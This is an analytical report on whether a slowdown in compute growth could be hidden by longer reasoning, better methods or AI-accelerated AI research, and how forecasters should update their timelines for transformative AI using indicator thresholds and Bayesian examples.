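Scores can also hide a real slowdown. A developer who can't afford a much larger training run can still raise scores by letting the finished model reason for longer before it answers.

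Ord estimated how much of the first reasoning models' improvement came from RL and how much from longer answers. He used Epoch AI's data on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed that its base model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far the base model fell below that line at its own, much shorter answer length. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

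| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had suggested, from the same data, that training and longer answers each accounted for about half of the gain. They compared the base model with the reasoning model when its reasoning was switched off. As they noted, the reasoning model still wrote about twice as much as the base model, so part of the gain they credited to training may have come from length.

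The division is somewhat artificial because RL taught the model to make good use of a long answer. Without that training, the extra tokens might have helped much less. The division is also based on one pair of models from one company, and Ord's assumption about the base model could be wrong.

Unlike the cost of training, the cost of longer answers recurs with every question, though it shrinks as tokens get cheaper. Token prices fell nearly 60 percent between May and November 2026, according to Nvidia's finance chief. If they kept falling at that rate, an answer with 30 times as many tokens would cost as much after about 22 months as the short one did at the start. The extra cost of any particular level of ability is therefore temporary, but a developer who relies on ever longer answers to set records will keep paying extra for the newest records.

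This might not hide a slowdown for long. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models listed earlier were OpenAI's Pro versions, which spend more compute on each answer. But o3-pro scored only 0.4 ECI points above o3, and GPT-5 Pro only 0.3 above GPT-5. Each gain equals about ten days of normal progress, though the uncertainty in each score is several times larger than the gain. Most of the improvement from reasoning seems to have come when models first learned to reason at length, and a developer can't repeat that step.

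Evaluators can check whether longer answers are hiding a slowdown in model improvement by giving every model the same budget of tokens or dollars per question. A hidden slowdown would show up as scores that level off at a fixed budget while records set with unlimited budgets keep rising.

### Better methods

Algorithmic progress can also offset slower compute growth, but only if it speeds up. Effective compute, the product of training compute and the gain from better methods, grows 15× a year if compute grows 5× and methods improve 3×. The table shows the effect of halving compute growth while methods keep improving at the same rate. It gives the loss of pace on a logarithmic scale because scores tend to rise by similar amounts for each tenfold increase in effective compute.

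| Yearly gain from methods | Effective compute growth before | Effective compute growth after | Loss of pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 10× | 5× | 30% |
| 3× | 15× | 7.5× | 26% |
| 6× | 30× | 15× | 20% |

The yearly gain from methods would have to double, for example from 3× to 6×, just as compute growth halved to hide the slowdown completely. Outsiders might not notice the doubling, because Epoch AI's range for the present rate was 2× to 6×, which includes both values.

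Human researchers alone would struggle to produce such a jump, especially with fewer new chips for experiments, so the use of AI in AI research matters a lot.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

From August to October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to answer this question. It examined training compute, staffing and test scores, including those of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of improvement had doubled, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

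Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

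The speed-up estimated from the public evidence depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give a speed-up of 1.1× to 2.9×, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4×. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

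Ord reached 1.4× in a different way. He argued that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which would normally give a one-off jump. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one Anthropic hadn't redacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

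The most interesting alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. It argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and then progressed at a roughly steady rate. So Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning RL, about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. This explanation fits the public scores well, but it can't be tested against the redacted evidence. METR said that evidence had made it take the doubling more seriously.

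Employees' estimates of their own productivity are not conclusive. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff put their productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Data from OpenAI suggest slower progress in ordinary research work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time. From June to October, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because the companies and measures differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that a doubling on benchmarks means a doubling everywhere.

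### How much could it hide?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress. Part of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.

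Hiding a compute slowdown takes a far smaller labour speed-up, of about 2.7 times. The yearly gain from methods would have to rise from 3× to 6×, which is 1.63 times as fast on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 ÷ ln 3), and squaring 1.63 gives the labour speed-up. The required speed-up would rise over time, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and slower compute growth allows fewer experiments than planned.

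The next table applies the same arithmetic to the disputed estimates for Anthropic. A pace of 1 is the historical rate, with 5× growth in compute and 3× in methods. Halving compute growth to 2.5× lowers the pace by 0.26, not counting any effect on experiments.

| Estimate of Anthropic's current pace | Part due to AI, if AI causes 80% of the speed-up | Pace after a compute slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
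| 1.1 (the lowest of the benchmark analyses) | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| 2 (METR) | 0.8 | 1.74 |

Even on Ord's estimate, AI's contribution would slightly outweigh the loss from a compute slowdown. Growth in scores would slow visibly only if the speed-up from AI had finished before compute growth fell. If both happened together, the trend could look normal, and Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year is compatible with that. It is equally compatible with no slowdown, since Anthropic may have spent much of the past year catching up with OpenAI.

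None of this amounts to self-sustaining acceleration, in which each model speeds up work on the next by more than the one before. If it did, the speed-up would keep growing, but the public scores fit a single change of slope. METR heard that most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI assistance rather than autonomous work. Rodriguez says that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the research from end to end, still under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. Amodei says that current models can't yet create their successors on their own.

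The evidence against acceleration is thin, though, because a year of scores from a handful of models can't rule out a gradual acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it wasn't confident and had changed its view several times during the assessment. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

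Limits on the use of AI in AI research would weaken this offset. A 14-day wait is probably too short to matter much, but a wait of several months could expose a compute slowdown that better methods had been hiding. Scores would rise more slowly soon after the rule took effect, so most people would blame the rule.

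## How should forecasters change their timelines as the signals arrive?

A forecaster who detects a compute slowdown has to decide how far to move the expected date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The right adjustment depends on how closely AI progress follows compute and whether the forecast already allowed for a slowdown.

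### Why the yearly chance might fall

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI requires, so each large increase in compute is another chance to reach it. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, these increases are coming unusually fast this decade. If models still fall short around 2030, the next increases will come much more slowly, and the wait could last decades.

Suppose each 2,000-fold increase in compute has a 30 percent chance of being enough. Nesov's training systems grow that much in the six years from 2022 to 2028, so the yearly chance is about 6 percent. The next 2,000-fold increase takes 17 to 22 years in the scenarios described earlier, so the yearly chance drops to about 2 percent.

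This calculation treats every tenfold increase as equally likely to be decisive. A forecaster who thinks present methods are nearly sufficient would put most of the chance on the next few increases, which come before the slowdown. One who thinks researchers still lack an important idea would put little weight on compute. In both cases, a slowdown changes the forecast less than Nesov's argument implies.

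The calculation also assumes that compute determines the pace of progress. The next table starts with a 10 percent chance per year, which then varies with the growth of effective compute, a measure that includes gains from better methods.

| Yearly compute growth | Yearly chance if methods still improve 3× a year | Yearly chance if methods slow in proportion to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5× | 10% | 10% |
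| 2.5× | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| 1.4× | 5.4% | 2.2% |

The last column follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, whose web app converts any assumed compute path into a path for METR's time horizon. A slowdown to 2.5× a year cuts the yearly chance by between a quarter and about two-fifths. The drop is as large as Nesov's only if compute growth falls to 1.4× a year and progress in methods slows with it.

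The drop would also come late, because progress could trail compute by two or three years. Neither column accounts for AI systems that speed up AI research, which could keep the yearly chance steady or raise it. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect a lower chance in the 2030s, but a weak one to expect a sharp fall in 2028.

### What published forecasts assume about compute

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, treats compute most explicitly. Its model combines projected compute with human and AI research to predict when AI will reach various milestones. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that, in most simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can.

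That post also shows how much a change in the compute forecast can matter. The group had made its expected date for a superhuman coder about five years later. About one of those years came from slower projected growth in the leading developer's compute and staff. The largest share, about two years, came from changes in how the model handles AI's help with research.

In late November, the latest update listed by the AI Futures Project was still the one from August 2026. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, gives this a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. The forecasting model gave 70 percent and nearly 90 percent, which he thought too confident.

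These forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a government-imposed pause wouldn't change them. A chip shortage should change them, but only once the forecasters enter it into the model. The August version still used compute data from December 2025, although Halstead had since come to expect more capital spending.

New data might hardly change the near-term forecasts. In the group's simplest method, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers 2 times as fast and that an automated coder corresponds to 20 times. The gain over unaided speed (the multiplier minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, until about May 2028. The calculation doesn't include compute, and a slowdown that first affects models in 2029 would come too late to change that date.

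Kokotajlo's December 2025 list of evidence that would change his mind included benchmark trends, coding speed and revenue, but not construction or chip orders. He would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. (He said that the list was far from complete.)

Toby Ord's forecast already includes a slowdown. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 percent interval from about three years to more than a hundred. One of his reasons is that companies can't keep raising spending and redirecting chips to AI at the rate of recent years. He also says that one of the most common mistakes in AI forecasting is to assume inputs will keep scaling at the same rate.

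In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a February 2026 online discussion of his essays, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and expected the boost to AI progress from growing compute to fall by about half. News of a slowdown should therefore change his dates less than those of someone who expects 5× growth to continue. Strong compute growth through 2028, with normal returns, should make his dates earlier. He accepts that a new way of using compute could replace the current ones when they stop producing gains.

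The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, and Metaculus collects predictions from the public. Neither calculates its dates from a compute path, so their medians would move only if participants noticed the news and thought it important. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of questions on Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, that gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. A slowdown in 2029 would have little time to affect a 2030 median.

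Survey forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 under one definition of advanced AI and 2116 under another. A 69-year difference caused by wording would hide a revision of two or three years prompted by chip sales. Forecasters can avoid this by asking the same people the same question before and after the news.

Forecasters have recently changed their timelines in response to evidence about compute. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that in 2025, analysts came to expect slower progress after signs that most of the gain in reasoning models came from longer answers. But ECI scores kept rising at about the same pace. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

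### Thresholds to fix in advance

A forecaster who watches several indicators can often find one that looks bad. If eight indicators each had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 57 percent. Forecasters can limit this problem by choosing the indicators, thresholds and dates before the data arrive.

Some forecasts of training compute are already precise enough to score. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It also projected that the hardware for the largest cluster in 2030 would cost $200 billion, with a range of $30 billion to $1 trillion. But the model count depends on what companies disclose, and the 2030 hardware cost will be known too late to serve as a warning.

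The thresholds below are proposals that a forecasting site could turn into questions. Warning times run to the first scores of an affected model.

| Indicator | Publisher | Warning time | Sign of a slowdown | Check | Likeliest false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue of the leading AI developer | Company filings, press | About 3 years | Less than doubles during 2027 | End of 2027 | A price war |
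| US data center construction starts | Cleanview | 33–39 months | January–June total below 1.8 times that of a year earlier | Mid-2027 | A few very large buildings start late |
| Planned 2027 capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | Company reports | 1–2 years | Below $1 trillion in total | Mid-2027 | Companies rent more and build less |
| Nvidia's revenue forecast for the year to January 2028 | Nvidia | About 1 year | Growth cut from 75% to below 35% | Mid-2027 | Lower chip prices |
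| Computing power of AI chips sold | Epoch AI | 9–15 months | Latest quarter below twice that of a year earlier | Mid-2027 and end of 2027 | A lull between chip generations |
| Largest single data center | Epoch AI | 6–9 months | No site above 2.5 million H100-equivalents | End of 2027 | One project opens a few months late |
| Largest training run | Epoch AI | None | No published estimate above 10²⁸ FLOP | End of 2027 | Companies don't disclose their runs |
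| Best ECI scores | Epoch AI | None | Growth during 2027 below 10 points a year, within one edition of the index | End of 2027 | Companies withhold their best models |

The thresholds for capital spending, Nvidia's forecast and chip sales all correspond to computing power doubling in a year. If performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year, spending has to grow about 34 percent for computing power to double. A threshold of 2.5× would be too high for chip sales, because they have been growing at about that rate and ordinary variation would often put them below it.

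Revenue comes first because investors look at it before they pay for the next round of data centers. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* made this argument and added that forecasters can observe revenue, while the size of the total AI market is mostly speculation. Nesov suggested that a product only mildly useful to everyone in the world might earn around $100 billion a year, as today's technology giants do. He thought a single AI company could then sustain a $200 billion project every two years, enough for 5 gigawatts of data centers with the newest chips. If spending stayed at that level, compute growth would still slow.

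The training-run threshold is the least useful of the eight. If runs grow 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest will reach about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027. At 2.5× a year, it will reach about 5 × 10²⁷. The threshold of 10²⁸ is roughly midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The same method gives a threshold of about 3 × 10²⁷ for the end of 2026, and no published estimate has reached it. A forecaster who relied only on published estimates would already have declared a slowdown, even though nobody outside the companies knows the size of most of the year's largest runs.

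Returns from reinforcement learning are missing from the table because nobody publishes regular measurements of them. Annually repeating the open-model tests described earlier would provide these measurements.

### Two warnings about chips

Suppose chip sales miss their threshold in mid-2027 and Nvidia then cuts its forecast. All the probabilities in this example are illustrations, not estimates.

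The forecaster starts with a 50 percent chance of a compute slowdown by 2029. Weak chip sales are 70 percent likely if a slowdown is coming and 20 percent likely if it isn't. The ratio of these two chances, called the likelihood ratio, is 3.5. For a cut in Nvidia's forecast, considered alone, the chances with and without a coming slowdown are 50 and 10 percent respectively, so the ratio is 5.

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. After the first signal, odds of 1 to 1 become 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78 percent. If the second signal were independent of the first, the odds would rise to 17.5 to 1, or 95 percent.

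But the two signals aren't independent, because a lull between chip generations could cause both. Suppose weak sales raise the chance of a forecast cut from 10 to 30 percent if no slowdown is coming, and from 50 to 60 percent if one is. The cut is then only twice as likely under a slowdown (60 ÷ 30), so the final odds of a slowdown are 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5 percent.

To judge how much a second signal adds, a forecaster can assume that the first was a false alarm and ask how surprising the second would then be. If weak chip sales reflected only a lull between chip generations, a cut in Nvidia's forecast wouldn't be very surprising. A fall in construction starts would be more surprising, because such a lull gives developers little reason to delay buildings they need in 2029. Weak chip sales and weak construction together would therefore be stronger evidence of a slowdown than two bad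 numbers from Nvidia. They still aren't fully independent, because a loss of investor confidence could affect both.

### From a slowdown to a date

To turn this into a timeline, the forecaster needs the chance of transformative AI with and without a slowdown. In this illustration, the chance by the end of 2030 is 35 percent without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. By the end of 2035, it is 70 and 40 percent. If *p* is the probability of a slowdown, the forecast is

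*p* × chance with a slowdown + (1 − *p*) × chance without one

| Evidence | Chance of a slowdown by 2029 | Transformative AI by 2030 | Transformative AI by 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 50% | 27.5% | 55% |
| Both signals | 87.5% | 22% | 44% |
| Both signals, wrongly treated as independent | 95% | 21% | 42% |
| One signal, and the other fails to appear | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| Neither signal appears | 22% | 32% | 63% |

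Both signals together lower the 2030 forecast by about 6 percentage points and the 2035 forecast by 11. The later date moves more because compute that already exists or is under construction largely determines the models of the years to 2029. A slowdown has little time to affect progress by 2030 but several more years by 2035. (In relative terms, both forecasts fall by a fifth, because the example reduces both chances in the same proportion.)

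The signals also move the median date from around the start of 2035 to later than 2035. A forecaster who publishes only a median would therefore report a delay even though the chance of transformative AI by 2030 had barely changed.

Treating the signals as independent makes a difference of only 1 or 2 points here. It would matter more with five or six related signals, because the error multiplies with each one. It also matters more to anyone whose decision depends on the slowdown itself, such as an investor choosing whether to finance a power plant.

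The most uncertain numbers are the chances of transformative AI with and without a slowdown. A gap of 15 points by 2030 is surprisingly wide if slower compute growth is the only cause. Suppose the 35 percent chance without a slowdown comes from an equal chance in each year from 2027 to 2030, and a slowdown cuts the chance in 2029 and 2030 to 57 percent of its normal level, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. The total chance with a slowdown is then about 29 percent, not 20 percent.

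One possible explanation for the remaining 9 points is that investors are more likely to stop spending if AI models have disappointed them, in which case transformative AI was probably further away to begin with. Forecasters should therefore push their dates back further for a slowdown caused by weak demand than for one caused by a shortage of chips or electricity. Extending the shortage calculation to 2035 gives about 54 percent instead of 40.

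The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of a slowdown after both signals | By 2030, before and after | By 2035, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 87.5% | 27.5% → 22% | 55% → 44% |
| Starting chance of a slowdown is 25% | 70% | 31% → 24.5% | 62.5% → 49% |
| Starting chance is 75% | 95% | 24% → 21% | 47.5% → 41% |
| Weaker signals, with ratios of 1.5 and 1.2 | 64% | 27.5% → 25% | 55% → 51% |
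| A shortage causes the slowdown (29% by 2030, 54% by 2035) | 87.5% | 32% → 30% | 62% → 56% |

The forecaster who began with a 25 percent chance of a slowdown needs to change their timeline the most. The one who began at 75 percent had already included most of the delay, as Ord has.

A forecaster who expects AI to take over much of AI research should use a narrower gap. If the chance by 2035 were 65 percent even with a slowdown, both signals would lower the forecast by only 2 points.

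### If no warning has come by 2028

In the example, the absence of both signals lowers the chance of a slowdown by 2029 from 50 to 22 percent. A forecaster also has to account for another year having passed without transformative AI. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in each year to 2030, its absence in 2027 removes about 10 of the 35 percentage points in the forecast without a slowdown and 5 of the 20 in the forecast with one.

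After both adjustments, the January 2028 forecast is about 25 percent by 2030, down from 27.5, and 60 percent by 2035, up from 55. The chance for 2030 falls slightly despite the good news about compute because less time is left. The chance for 2035 rises because compute is now more likely to keep growing at its old pace.

The absence of a signal is stronger evidence against a slowdown if the signal reliably appears before real ones. If an indicator catches only 40 percent of slowdowns and has a 10 percent false alarm rate, its absence lowers the chance of a slowdown from 50 percent to just 40 percent. The lack of a published record for a large training run is even weaker evidence in either direction while companies keep the numbers private.

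Construction data would be the most reassuring signal. Sites that developers start building by the end of 2027 should provide the compute for models whose scores appear until around late 2030 or early 2031. If construction starts had kept growing at least 1.8× a year, a shortage of buildings would be unlikely to slow progress before then, though developers could still lack the power, chips or money to use them.

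Growth of 5× would still be unsustainable through the 2030s, because the largest run would need a growing share of the world's chips. A forecaster who sees no warning by 2028 should therefore assign a lower probability to a slowdown by 2029, but move much of the probability they removed to the years just after.
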